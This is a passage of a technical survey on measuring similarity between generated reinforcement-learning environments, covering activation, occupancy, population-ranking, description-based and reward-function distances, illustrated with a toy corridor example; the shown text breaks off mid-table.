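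Generated worlds avoid much of this difficulty because an agent like SIMA 2 always receives frames and uses a keyboard and mouse. But the same key or image can mean different things in different worlds. The key for "right" moves the agent left in corridor D, and a red bar may show health in one game and danger in another. Precog-RM converts every benchmark's data to text, yet it still failed on unfamiliar benchmarks. When trained on all the benchmarks, it matched encoders that specialized in one. An encoder for generated worlds would probably need equally broad training.

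### Using the agent's own activations

Another option is to use the agent itself as the encoder. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this in Q-DEG, which searches for simulated environments where a robot often fails. A large model controls the robot, taking camera images and a written instruction as input and outputting movements. Q-DEG varies 25 numbers that set the positions of the objects, camera and light, and some of the colors. It repairs any environment that no longer fits the instruction, for example by moving a bowl back next to a plate.

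Q-DEG has the robot attempt each environment four times. At the start of each attempt, it records the activations in the controller's last hidden layer before the part that produces movements. It averages these over the four attempts and reduces the result to two numbers, which assign the environment to a cell in a 100 × 100 grid. The search tries to maximize the sum of the highest failure rates found in each cell, so a second environment that produces similar activations adds little. An environment where all four attempts fail counts as zero, because the controller trains on its own successful attempts in the next stage.

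Zhao and colleagues tested this with three controllers. Training on Q-DEG's environments made them more robust in difficult, unfamiliar environments than training on environments from a random search or from a search for failures alone. This training also helped the robots' skills carry over from simulation to the real world. These comparisons support searching for variety as well as failure. They don't show that activations are the best measure of variety, because neither alternative measured variety another way, such as by the 25 settings themselves.

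Activations have an advantage over the other embeddings when the instruction sets the task. An agent sees the same first frame whether it is told to find a lollipop or to leave by the back door, but the instruction can change its activations. Activations from different worlds are comparable only if they come from the same network, because the coordinates of separately trained networks don't correspond. If the network has never trained on a world's reward, its activations can't reflect that reward unless it is visible or the instruction describes it.

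Recording activations only at the start suits Q-DEG, whose environments look different from the start. It would fail in the corridors, because A, B, D and E all begin with the same frame of M in a forest, so a shared agent given the same instruction has the same activations in all four. Only C, the desert with A's task, would be distinguishable. The swapped controls in D affect the activations only after the agent has pressed a key, and a door that doesn't open affects them only once the agent reaches it. Recording activations throughout the rollout would capture such events, but the embedding would then depend on where the agent goes, and averaging the activations would lose their order.

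## Comparing worlds by where agents go and how well they score

Any agent leaves a record of where it went and how much reward it collected, whereas activations are specific to one network. Most methods that compare worlds by such records come from unsupervised environment design, in which a program (the teacher) chooses levels for an agent (the student) to train on. A level is one setting of an adjustable world, such as one arrangement of walls in a maze. The teacher needs a measure of how much levels differ, or it may give the student many near-identical mazes.

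### DIPLR

A well-known teacher, PLR⊥, generates levels at random and keeps those with high regret, the gap between the best possible total reward in a level and the student's total. *Generalization through Diversity* (Li, Varakantham and Li, 2023) points out that two nearly identical levels can both have high regret, even though training on one makes the other redundant.

Their method, DIPLR, runs the current student in two levels and collects the states it visits and the actions it takes there. These pairs serve as samples from each level's occupancy distribution,

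ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

the discounted frequency of each state and action, where γ is the discount factor. DIPLR then computes the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions:

W(ρ₁, ρ₂) = ( min over ψ of E[ d(x, y)ᵖ ] )^(1/p).

Here x is a state-action pair from the first level, y is one from the second, and d is a distance between them. The plan ψ specifies how much of the first distribution moves to each point of the second, and the formula uses the plan that gives the smallest W. With p = 1 and equally many samples on each side, W is the average distance between paired samples in the best one-to-one matching. For example, if the samples are at positions 0 and 1 in the first level and 0 and 3 in the second, the best matching pairs 0 with 0 and 1 with 3, so W is the average of 0 and 2, which is 1. When two levels have no states in common, W still reflects how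 far apart their states are, while the more common Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite.

Li and colleagues give three reasons for not encoding the level itself, for example by its parameters. First, such an encoding ignores the moves the student will make in the level. Second, parameters don't fully determine a level. In BipedalWalker, where a two-legged robot crosses an obstacle course, they set ranges for things like stump height, and the actual values are chosen at random, so identical parameters can produce very different courses. Third, parameters come in different units, and someone has to decide how to scale them for each kind of world. This third objection also applies to DIPLR, whose distance d has to combine speeds, joint angles and motor torques in BipedalWalker.

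In DIPLR, a level's novelty is its distance to the nearest level in the teacher's collection. The teacher ranks levels by novelty and by regret, and chooses the next one by a weighted mix of the two rankings. On eight hand-designed mazes that the students had not trained on, DIPLR beat PLR⊥ by more than 20%. It also did better on obstacle courses and racing tracks.

Li and colleagues then tested diversity without regret. It matched or beat PLR⊥ in the mazes and beat it on five of the six obstacle courses. They conclude that diversity contributes more than regret, and that the two work best together.

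However, PLR⊥ doesn't measure true regret. As *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) explains, this would require knowing the best policy, so practical methods use substitutes. PLR⊥ uses the positive value loss,

(1/T) Σₜ max( Σₖ≥ₜ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ , 0 ), with δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

V(s) is the student's estimate of the reward still to come from state s, and s′ is the next state. δ is positive when a step turns out better than expected, and λ controls how quickly the weight on later values of δ falls.

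This can fail badly in the corridors. A student trained in A expects a total reward of 10 from either M or R. If we put it in B, where the reward is in L, it still walks to R, and each step gives δ = 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. No surprise is positive, so the loss is 0, as in A, even though the student's true regret in B is 10.

The experiments therefore show that diversity beat an estimate of regret. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) cites earlier evidence that common estimates of regret largely track the success rate. It also compares fourteen training curricula, not including DIPLR, on five simulated four-legged robots. No curriculum was among the best on every robot and set of test terrains, which is a reason to be careful about generalizing from experiments in three kinds of world. The curriculum most often among the best, in 13 of 20 comparisons,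 moves a robot to harder terrain when it succeeds.

Better training is only indirect evidence that the distances group worlds by task, because they could help a student without doing so. *Policy Search, Retrieval, and Composition via Task Similarity in Collaborative Agentic Systems* (2025) examined the grouping more directly. It computed Wasserstein embeddings for mazes that came in pairs, where both mazes in a pair had the same number of rooms but differed in size. The embeddings mostly grouped mazes by size, and mazes from the same pair were generally not the most similar.

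### Occupancy in the corridors

Suppose we number the cells L, M and R as −1, 0 and 1, and record the first two cells an agent occupies. An agent that always presses "right" occupies M and R in both A and B, so the distance between these worlds is 0 although their tasks are opposite. If we instead train an agent in each world, the cells are M and R in A, and M and L in B. One plan with the least total movement leaves one sample in M and moves the other by two cells, from R to L, so the average distance moved is 1.

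The table gives each world's distance from A. The last column also records the keys, and d is 1 larger when two samples have different keys.

| World | Always "right", cells | Trained in each world, cells | Trained in each world, cells and keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (opposite reward) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| C (desert) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D (controls swapped) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| E (shaping term) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Comparing trained agents gives the right answer for the task in every row of the middle column. E's distance from A stays at 0 however large its shaping term is, because shaping doesn't change the best behavior. In embeddings that include the rewards, by contrast, a large shaping term could push E farther from A than B is.

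C is at 0 only because the samples are cells. If they were frames, the difference between forest and desert would reappear. One could instead estimate the agent's position from the video, but position leaves out other parts of the state, such as whether the agent has the key.

Whether policies are compared by actions or by states can also change which ones appear more alike. In a grid-world example from *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* (2023), two policies act differently in seven states, and a third differs from the first only in the initial state. Measured by actions, the first two are √7 apart, while the first and third are 1 apart. But a single different action at the start can send an agent along an entirely different route, so the first and third could be further apart when measured by the states they visit.

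*Learning to Score Behaviors for Guided Policy Optimization* (Pacchiano, Parker-Holder et al., 2019) lets the user choose how to summarize each trajectory, for example by its final state, its list of actions or its total reward. It then computes Wasserstein distances between the summaries. The paper compares policies in one world, but the same summaries could be used to compare worlds. Total reward would not distinguish the corridors, because agents trained in them collect 10 in each of A, B, C and D.

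When two occupancy distributions share a reward function, the Wasserstein distance W between them limits how much their rewards can differ. If the reward changes by at most K per unit of distance d, the average rewards differ by at most K × W, and the discounted totals by at most K × W / (1 − γ). *How does Your RL Agent Explore?* (2024) uses a bound of this kind to compare policies in the same world. The bound doesn't apply between A and B because their reward functions differ. The agent that always presses "right" has the same occupancy in both, but collects 10 in A and 0 in B.

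### CENIE

DIPLR computes a Wasserstein distance between every pair of levels in the collection. Each distance is slow to compute, and a collection of 4,000 levels has about 8 million pairs. DIPLR also considers only the current collection, so a level can count as novel even if the student recently practiced on a similar one. *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (Teoh, Li and Varakantham, 2025) proposes an alternative, CENIE, which compares a new level with the student's past experience as a whole.

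CENIE keeps a long list of the student's recent state-action pairs, dropping the oldest as new ones arrive. It fits a Gaussian mixture to them, which is a weighted sum of bell curves that is high where the student has often been and low elsewhere. The student then tries the new level. If it produces the pairs x₁, …, xₙ, and p is the density of the mixture, the level's novelty is

−(1/n) Σ log p(xₜ).

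A pair in a familiar region with a density of 0.5 contributes 0.69 to this average, while a pair in a rare region with a density of 0.01 contributes 4.6.

Teoh and colleagues added this score to PLR⊥ and to ACCEL, a teacher that edits earlier levels to make new ones. On the obstacle courses, it increased the share of the state-action space that the student covered from 43.4% to 55.3% with PLR⊥, and from 42.5% to 47.6% with ACCEL. These percentages are rough because they come from reducing the data to two dimensions and counting occupied squares. Higher coverage does not necessarily mean greater skill, since students trained with ACCEL covered less than those trained with PLR⊥ but did better on new courses.

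The clearest gain was in a 51 × 51-tile maze, far larger than any in training. Students trained with PLR⊥ solved it less than 10% of the time, and adding CENIE raised this to nearly 50%. Students trained with ACCEL already solved it about half the time, and adding CENIE made little difference. On 20 replicas of Formula One tracks, the mean scores were 392 for PLR⊥, 465 for novelty alone, 499 for DIPLR and 553 for novelty combined with regret.

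Novelty alone beat estimated regret on the tracks and in six of the eight standard mazes. But on the obstacle courses it only tied with PLR⊥, and it did worse than ACCEL's regret score. It also did slightly worse than ACCEL's regret score in the mazes. Whether diversity matters more than regret therefore depends on the kind of world and on how the teacher makes its levels.

Teoh and colleagues consider it notable that their score doesn't depend on a reward function, but this is a weakness for sorting worlds by task. By this score, corridor B is completely familiar to a student trained in corridor A, because the student sees the same frames and presses the same keys in both. If the states are frames, C counts as novel, although the student already knows its task.

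CENIE also doesn't give a distance between two worlds. Two worlds can both score high for unrelated reasons. One could fit the mixture to rollouts from one world and score the other against it, but the result would depend on which world was used for the fit.

### Ranking many agents

Scores do contain information about reward, and the scores of several agents contain much more than one agent's. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced POET*, built a distance on this idea. POET is a program that keeps inventing obstacle courses and training agents to cross them. Its first version measured novelty by hand-picked features such as the width of gaps. Enhanced POET uses a measure called PATA-EC, which needs no knowledge of the terrain:

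1. Run every agent, current and archived, in the new world and record the scores.
2. Clip scores that fall below a lower bound or above an upper one.
3. Replace the scores with ranks, scaled to run from −0.5 to 0.5.
4. Compare two worlds by the straight-line distance between their lists of ranks.

The idea is that a new kind of challenge changes which agents do best. For example, an agent that walked with one leg raised came last on flat ground, because this wasted energy, but first on a course full of stumps, because the raised leg cleared them. Clipping the scores removes differences between agents that all fail outright or have all mastered the course.

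One agent in the corridors always presses "right" and another always presses "left". The totals are for an endless episode.

| World | "Right" agent's total | "Left" agent's total | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0.5, −0.5 |
| B | 0 | 10 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 0.5, −0.5 |
| D | 0 | 10 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| E | 9 | −1 | 0.5, −0.5 |

A, C and E coincide, and B lies 1.41 away from them. This comparison didn't require training an agent in each world. The desert makes no difference because these agents ignore what they see. Shaping lowers both totals in E by the same amount, so the ranks don't change. But clipping can change the ranks. If the shaping values were ten times as large, the totals in E would be 0 and −10, and clipping them at a lower bound of 0 would make them tie.

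PATA-EC also puts B and D at distance 0, because pressing "left" is best in both. This is wrong for cataloguing goals but right for predicting where an existing agent will work without retraining, at least if the agent ignores its observations.

An agent that uses what it sees can distinguish B from D. Suppose a third agent always heads for R, and changes keys if it sees itself moving the wrong way. It collects 0 in B, but 8.1 in D, where its first mistake uses up two steps. If tied agents share their average rank, B and D are now 0.35 apart. They merged earlier because of the agents we chose, and a more varied group would partly separate them. With these three agents, D is still much closer to B than to A, since two of the three don't use what they see.

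Wang and colleagues tested PATA-EC in the original POET, where they could compare it with the hand-designed measure. With PATA-EC, POET produced courses that were just as varied and difficult, but used 82% more computation. PATA-EC also works for worlds without convenient parameters. Enhanced POET could therefore draw its terrain with small neural networks, even though the researchers saw no obvious way to measure the distance between them. A full run took about 12 days on 750 processor cores.

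### What one success reveals about another

If an agent that can do one task can usually also do a second, the two tasks probably require similar skills. Mahajan, Tzannetos and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Embeddings for Sequential Tasks Using Population of Agents*, turn this into a measure of similarity. Pick an agent at random from a population, and let Oᵢ be 1 if it succeeds at task i and 0 if it fails. The similarity of tasks i and j is the mutual information

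I(Oᵢ; Oⱼ) = H(Oᵢ) − H(Oᵢ | Oⱼ).

H(Oᵢ) is the entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain the outcome is. It is 1 bit when half the agents succeed, and 0 when all of them succeed or all fail. H(Oᵢ | Oⱼ) is the uncertainty left once we know how the agent did at task j.

For example, suppose an agent succeeds in a corridor if it is in the rewarded cell after four steps. One of the four agents in the population starts with "right" and switches permanently to "left" if the first step earns no reward.

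| Agent | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "right" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always "left" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Switches if unrewarded | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alternates "right" and "left" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent's result in A determines its result in C, so the similarity of A and C is 1 bit, the maximum. One of the two agents that succeed in A also succeeds in B, as does one of the two that fail in A. An agent's result in A therefore doesn't help predict its result in B, and the similarity of A and B is 0. B and D are again identical by this measure.

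But if we keep only the first two agents, the similarity of A and B rises to 1 bit, because success in one guarantees failure in the other. Mutual information can be equally high whether success in one world predicts success or failure in the other, so with a population of narrow specialists, opposite tasks can look the same. The ordinary correlation between the outcomes is −1 here, which would show that the tasks are opposites.

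Mahajan and colleagues built their populations of about 25 to 135 agents by saving copies of an agent as it learned. To make the agents more varied, they blocked some actions in some training runs or trained on only some of the tasks. They then trained a network to embed tasks as vectors, so that more similar tasks have a larger inner product and harder tasks have longer vectors.

In a world where doors require different keys, the embeddings formed a cluster for each set of keys the agent had to collect. In a pole-balancing world, they formed two clusters according to which way each action moves the cart. Every pole-balancing task has the same goal, so separating these two clusters is like separating corridors A and D.

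The team scored the clusters from −1 to 1 by how well they matched groups the researchers had identified by intuition. The scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.81 across four worlds. A more conventional network, which learned its embeddings by predicting rewards and next states, scored about 0 in three of the worlds and 0.24 in pole balancing. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that it performs poorly when tasks differ at only a few moments, such as when the agent picks up a key. This is a concern for any encoder that learns by reconstructing rewards and states, including ACRL's.

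The embeddings also predicted an agent's success on a task almost as well as possible, given its results on up to 20 other tasks. They were better than the edit distance between expert trajectories for picking the most similar task from ten options.

The method would need some changes to work on generated worlds. It requires tasks that an agent either completes or doesn't, and its network takes as input a complete description of the starting state, including the type of door or the direction of the force. A generated world supplies only a first frame, which is the same in corridors A and B. One could instead run the agents and compute the similarities directly, but every new world would then require new rollouts.

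### Choosing the probe

All of these distances depend on the probe policy, which is the agent or script whose rollouts we compare. A distance of 0 shows only that two worlds agree where the probe went.

| Probe | Cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | A few rollouts per world | Anything that takes many correct actions in a row |
| Fixed script | A few rollouts per world | Unrecorded rewards, and anything that requires reacting |
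| Current agent | Little extra during training | Rewards it can't see, and places it can't reach yet |
| Agent trained in each world | A full training run per world | Tasks it fails to learn |
| Population | Every agent in every world | Skills that no agent has |

An agent that acts at random rarely gets far. With six possible actions, the chance of making ten particular choices in a row is about 1 in 60 million. In the corridors, a random agent produces the same occupancy in A, B, D and E, even if we also record which key it presses in each cell. It presses both keys equally often in every cell, so swapping the controls doesn't change this record. A record that also includes the next state would reveal the swap, because it links each key to its effect.

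Comparing worlds by the current agent's behavior is convenient because a teacher has to run that agent anyway, but the distances between worlds change as the agent learns. Two mazes that begin with the same difficult jump look identical until the agent can make the jump, even though the rest of each maze may be entirely different. DIPLR therefore replaces its old trajectories with new ones throughout training.

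Training an agent in each world is the most direct way to reveal a hidden reward, but the compute required makes this hard to do for ten thousand worlds. It can also produce false differences between worlds when an agent fails to learn and wanders in a way unlike the behavior of agents in any other task. Training several agents per world helps identify these failures and chance differences between successful agents, but it multiplies the compute required.

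The same trained population of agents can be used to compare all the worlds, but it has to include agents with the relevant skills. When Mahajan and colleagues blocked every agent from picking up keys, the clusters for different sets of keys disappeared, leaving one cluster for tasks that require a key and one for tasks that don't.

A population of just two agents can be useful if one is much stronger than the other. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected 40 trajectories in each of 200 visual environments, half from a small model and half from a stronger one, to see both failures and successes. A language model broke the trajectories down into abilities, such as identifying the target's position. They then selected 30 environments that together covered all the core abilities with little overlap.

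Training on these 30 improved the results of the small model and a version twice its size by 96% on average, compared with 43% for all 200 and 45% for 30 chosen at random within human-made categories. Part of this average comes from tests on the selected environments, which differ between methods. On environments that no method had trained on, the small model gained 40%, compared with 8% for all 200 and 2% for the random 30. The behavior profiles account for only part of this gain. The selection also avoided environments whose training updates pulled the model in opposite directions, and without that rule the gain fell to 3%.

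Agents that follow instructions, such as SIMA 2, can substitute for training an agent in each world, with less compute. The same agent will take different routes through the candy store when told to go to the lollipop or to the back door. But these routes reflect how the agent interprets the instruction, not the judge model's scores. If the judge model also gives high scores for merely standing near the sweets, an agent that hasn't trained on those scores has no reason to stand there, so its rollouts won't reveal the incentive.

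## Describing rollouts in words

Distances between scores or routes can show that two worlds differ, but a person still has to watch the rollouts to see how. A vision-language model, which takes images or video along with text and produces text, can instead describe each world from its rollouts. A text encoder then turns the descriptions into embeddings, so we can measure the distances between them.

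### From video to description

Suzuki, Shimizu and Ogata (2025), in *Proprioception Enhances Vision Language Model in Generating Captions and Subtask Segmentations*, built a pipeline of this kind for recordings of a simulated robot arm:

1. GPT-4V, an early vision-language model, captions every 20th frame.
2. It combines the captions in groups of five, each covering a short stretch of movement.
3. It summarizes the results in one description of the whole task.
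4. A sentence encoder, trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together, turns each frame caption into 768 numbers.

Suzuki and colleagues used the last step to divide a recording into subtasks, starting a new subtask wherever two successive captions had a cosine similarity below 0.65. To compare worlds, one would embed the final description instead.

A free caption may describe the trees in one world and the goal in another. A fixed form avoids this because it has the same fields every time, such as the setting, goal, obstacles, effects of the actions and outcome. Someone who knows the rules of the corridors, which have no obstacles, might fill in the form as follows.

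| World | Setting | Goal | Effect of pressing "right" | Outcome of pressing "right" twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | forest | reach the right end and stay | moves right | success |
| B | forest | reach the left end and stay | moves right | failure |
| C | desert | reach the right end and stay | moves right | success |
| D | forest | reach the right end and stay | moves left | failure |
| E | forest | reach the right end and stay | moves right | success |

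If we embed each field separately, the distance between worlds X and Y can be

d(X, Y) = Σ w_f (1 − cos(x_f, y_f)),

where x_f and y_f are the embeddings of field f, and w_f is the weight we give that field. With all the weight on the goal, A, C, D and E coincide and B lies apart. Giving some weight to the effects of the actions separates D from the others. A developer who cares about scenery can add weight to the setting.

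People can also read and correct a form. If C's goal wrongly reads "cross the desert", anyone who knows the world can fix it, but nobody can spot the same mistake in a list of 768 numbers. A description can leave out the color of the walls but keep the color of a mushroom when the task depends on it, which an embedding of movement alone can't do. Words also let us compare worlds with different controls, since "fetch an object and bring it back" applies equally to a game played with a keyboard and to a robot arm. Zhu and colleagues' lists of abilities relied on this.

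### Descriptions written before anyone plays

Some systems describe a task in words before generating its world. In *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), a language model proposes a task in words and then writes the code for it, including the reward function, for a physics simulator. The system retrieves the most similar tasks from an archive of earlier task descriptions and code, and a language model judges whether the new task is interestingly different. If not, the system discards it before any agent trains on it.

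Faldor and colleagues give an example that resembles corridors A and B. A robot has to kick a ball into a moving target in one task and steer the ball around the target in another. The two tasks can share the same simulated world and differ only in their reward function. If the robot follows the same fixed script of actions in both, no video encoder could tell the tasks apart, but their descriptions differ.

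This works only if the code rewards the task that the description states. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model both to write environments as Python programs and to solve them. Its prompt for environments that involve software tools warns the model about several mismatches between an instruction and its success check. For example, the check may require at least five monitors in stock when the shop starts with eight, so the agent passes without doing anything. Another check looks for a product's name in a list of records in a way that can never match, so no agent can pass. In both cases the description states the task that the designer intended, but the check doesn't test whether the agent did it.

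World models such as Genie 3 also start from text, but it describes only the scene and not the task.

### Counting distinct worlds

Liu and colleagues also used text embeddings to measure how varied a whole collection of environments is. They sampled 330 environments from each training run, embedded them with a sentence encoder called SBERT, and computed a calibrated version of the Vendi score. To get the ordinary score for n items, put the similarity of each pair in an n × n table, with 1 for an item's similarity to itself. Divide the table by n and find its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ, which add up to 1. Then

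Vendi = exp( −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ ).

The result is an effective number of distinct items, ranging from 1 when all items are identical to n when no two have anything in common. If corridors A and C have similarity 1 and B has similarity 0 to both, the eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the score is 1.89. The score is below 2 because one kind of world appears twice and the other once.

SPADE's score, divided by n, was 0.68, equivalent to 68 distinct environments per 100. Its designer model receives a new passage from a collection of mathematics and science documents each time it writes an environment. Without the passages, the score fell to 0.04, and at one point the designer produced the same rotating maze 41 times in a row. The score is therefore good at detecting this kind of collapse.

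The variety score is a poor guide to what an agent will learn. In another run, the designer saw the passages but received no training and had no memory of earlier environments. Its environments were slightly more varied, at 0.70, but the agent's best average on eight benchmarks was only 40.5, compared with 58.3 for the full system and 50.2 for the model before any training. Even the run that collapsed peaked at 53.5 before declining. These runs differ in more than variety, so they don't show that variety does harm. A possible explanation is that the passages mainly vary the subject. A text encoder may place a puzzle about pendulums far from one about enzymes even if both require the agent to try values until one works.

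### Where the order of events disappears

A model that describes a rollout after watching it must first perceive what happened. Many video-language models do this badly when the order of events matters. In *Tracing the Arrow of Time*, Han, Cheng and colleagues (2026) study clips of physically irreversible events played forwards or backwards. People identified the direction correctly 89.2% of the time, compared with 59.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 52.6% for GPT-4o. Guessing would give 50%.

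A video-language model usually has three parts. A vision encoder turns the frames into tokens, a projector converts these into a smaller set that a language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. Han and colleagues first trained a small classifier on the output of several vision encoders to see whether it could recover the direction.

| Vision encoder | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| V-JEPA (larger version) | 88.8% |
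| InternVideo2, before training on captions | 81.1% |
| InternVideo2, after training on captions | 49.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL's encoder | 50.7% |
| DINOv2 | 50.0% |

Training on captions removed the direction from InternVideo2's last layers, but it was still readable in the middle ones.

The projector can also lose the temporal order. One common design, the Q-Former, gathers information from all the tokens into a fixed number of new ones. The full system with a Q-Former stayed near 50% even after training on forward and reversed clips. A simpler projector that kept all 16 time steps separate reached 92.0%. Merging the steps into four, with more spatial detail and the same total number of tokens, gave 78.8%. Han and colleagues' best system, with more tokens and a different language model, did better than people, at 98.1%. Without training on reversed clips, the same system scored 50.7%, so preserving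 the order up to the language model is not enough.

Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026), in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, instead locate the loss inside the language model. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a linear classifier recovered the direction with 73.1% accuracy after the vision encoder and 71.3% after the projector. Within the language model, accuracy fell from 67.9% at layer 9 to 51.4% at layer 18. The classifier received a different kind of input inside the language model, so the fall between those layers is more informative than the comparison with the encoder.

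Different classifiers probably explain much of the gap between the 73.1% that Qwen2.5-VL's encoder scores in one study and the 50.7% it scores in the other. Han and colleagues' classifier takes an average of the tokens, weighted by their content. If the encoder treats every frame separately, reversing the clip leaves that average unchanged, just as in frame pooling, so the classifier can do no better than chance. Qwen2.5-VL's encoder is close to this case because it blends neighboring frames but otherwise processes them separately. Sethuraman and colleagues' classifier received the frames' features in sequence, so it could use their order.

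Newer models are better at this, but they differ in how they determine the order of frames. In *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, Rahman (2026) reversed the frames of a video but left their position codes, which mark each frame's place in time, in the original order. On multiple-choice questions about the direction of movement, Qwen3-VL-8B gave the answer that fitted the reversed frames 65% of the time, while Molmo2-8B gave the answer that fitted the original video 67% of the time. When the codes matched the reversed frames, Qwen3-VL-8B recognized the reversed movement 79% of the time and Molmo2-8B 60% of the time.

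In Qwen3-VL-4B, a classifier's accuracy at recovering the frame order rose from 27% at layer 3 to 84% by layer 20. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost information about the direction of events over roughly the same layers, so there is no single layer at which these models all lose temporal information. Since models with similar benchmark scores can process the same video so differently, anyone comparing worlds should use the same model to describe all of them.

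Models also struggle to identify camera movements. Sethuraman and colleagues asked models to choose between panning left or right, tilting up or down, and zooming in or out. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 24.3%, compared with 98% for people and 16.7% for guessing. In a first-person world, most actions move or turn the camera, so a model with this weakness can't reliably describe their effects.

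### What the text encoder loses

A text encoder can lose distinctions that an accurate description makes. Suppose one world rewards an agent for fetching a key and then ringing a bell, and another rewards the opposite order. *RESUME* found a similarity of 0.98 between sentences that differ in this way. At that similarity, the Vendi score of the two worlds is 1.06, so they count as only slightly more than one distinct world.

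Text encoders can also react to differences that don't matter. Suzuki and colleagues' pipeline sometimes started a new subtask in the wrong place because the structure of the captions had changed.

Writing descriptions in a fixed form helps with both problems. If "first event" and "second event" are separate fields, the encoder compares fetching a key with ringing a bell, and their embeddings should be much further apart. Standard phrases for common events reduce accidental differences in wording. A language model can also compare the two descriptions directly, without the final embedding, as OMNI-EPIC does after retrieving the most similar tasks.

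### Training a describer on gameplay

Recordings of people playing a game can teach a model what the game's actions look like. In *Adapting Vision-Language Models for Evaluating World Models*, Hendriksen, Rashid and colleagues (2025) used such recordings to adapt PaliGemma 2, a small vision-language model, into UNIVERSE, which judges rollouts from world models. They took about 32,000 short clips from the combat game *Bleeding Edge*, with logs of the players' controls, and turned the logs into questions about what the character was doing and who it was. They trained only the projector, which has 0.07% of the model's parameters.

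Before this training, the PaliGemma models answered at most 29.7% of the action questions correctly. The choice of frames also mattered. With only two frames per clip, accuracy on multiple-choice action questions was 65.5% when both came from the start and 83.9% when they were spread over the clip.

The team then applied UNIVERSE to videos from WHAM, a world model of the same game, and had people grade its answers. UNIVERSE scored 75.0% for actions and 90.0% for characters on the map it had trained on. Its action scores on six other maps ranged from 66% to 83%. The human graders agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement. Hendriksen and colleagues cite this figure as a sign that UNIVERSE matches human judgment, but it only measures agreement among the graders.

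UNIVERSE could help fill in the part of a form that covers actions, although about a quarter of its answers would be wrong. It can't fill in the goal, because its clips last 14 frames and Hendriksen and colleagues say their questions don't cover reasoning about goals and causes.

### Giving the describer the actions and rewards

A model that describes rollouts can use recorded state as well as images. Suzuki and colleagues tested their pipeline with and without the robot's joint angles, gripper opening and hand position. The 22 recordings showed the arm opening a door or moving a cereal box into one of four compartments. In the door task, GPT-4V recognized the object and the action equally well with or without the robot data. With the data, its descriptions also gave directions, such as "downward", and in the cereal-box task they identified the compartment. The average description grew from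 25 words to 35. This is a small test of an old model, but the robot data supplied the kind of information that video-language models tend to miss.

For a generated world, the equivalent is a log of the keys pressed at each step. The log distinguishes corridor A from corridor D when their videos look the same. But a describer that can't see which way the agent moved may read "right" in D's log and report a move to the right, because the key's name suggests that effect. The log should therefore also include a measurement of the movement, for example from a point tracker or a latent action model.

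The rewards matter even more, since A and B can produce the same video. With the rewards, a describer can see that pressing "right" twice earns a reward in A but not in B. This rollout shows only that the right end of B gives no reward, so the describer also needs one that reaches the left end. In a setup like SIMA 2's, where the judge model scores whole attempts, one could give the describer several attempts with high and low scores and ask what distinguishes them.

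### Describing the expected task

The picture can still mislead a describer that has all this information. An agent wandering among the shelves of a candy store looks as if it is looking for sweets, even if the judge model rewards it for leaving by the back door. If the describer gives every candy store the goal "find sweets", the descriptions will group worlds by scenery, which they were supposed to leave out.

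Several experiments suggest that this is a serious risk. When Sethuraman and colleagues reversed a video of a burning candle, so that the candle grew, a model still described it as melting. They also cut an important action out of videos and asked for a summary of what remained. Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided inventing missing content in 38% of cases, compared with 78% for people. A model that fills gaps like this when describing a rollout could report that an agent picked up a key when the agent had only walked past it. When the video was blank, Gemini 2.5 Pro still usually answered questions about the order of steps in a procedure, choosing the option to abstain only 9.3% of the time.

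Rahman found the same tendency in smaller models. They made more mistakes on reversed clips, such as a construction site filmed over time and played backwards, than on the originals. In six of the seven models, 59% to 75% of these mistakes matched the normal direction of events, whereas about 37% of random mistakes would have. None of these studies covers the frontier models of late 2026, which may make fewer such errors.

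Telling the describer what the designer intended could make its descriptions less accurate. Sethuraman and colleagues gave models false claims about a video and attributed the claims to a supposed expert. People rejected 89.6% of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 78.9%, but the other ten models accepted more than half. The test included no true claims, so it doesn't show whether the models deferred to the expert or tended to agree with any claim. Either tendency would be a problem if the prompt included the intended task but the world rewarded something else.

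It is therefore safer to have the model describe the events and the rewarded steps before it sees the instruction, and to require the goal it names to explain the rewards. Giving it the same video with a different reward log tests whether it uses the rewards at all. For a pair of rollouts in which the agent walks to each end of the corridor, replacing A's rewards with B's should change the goal the model names from the right end to the left.

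## When two reward functions set the same task

A reward function defines exactly the goal that a description names in words. If the reward function is readable, for example because a language model wrote the world as a program, one can compare two worlds through their reward functions without training an agent in either. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, presents three distances between reward functions: EPIC, DARD and STARC. (EPIC is unrelated to OMNI-EPIC, the system that proposes tasks.) All three must account for the many different reward functions that set the same task.

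### Why subtracting rewards misleads

The obvious way to measure the distance between two reward functions is to subtract one world's reward from the other's at every step. The corridors have six possible moves, one for each key in each cell.

| Move | Reward in A | Reward in B | Reward in E |
|---|---|---|---|
| L to L | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| L to M | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| M to L | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| M to R | 1 | 0 | 1.8 |
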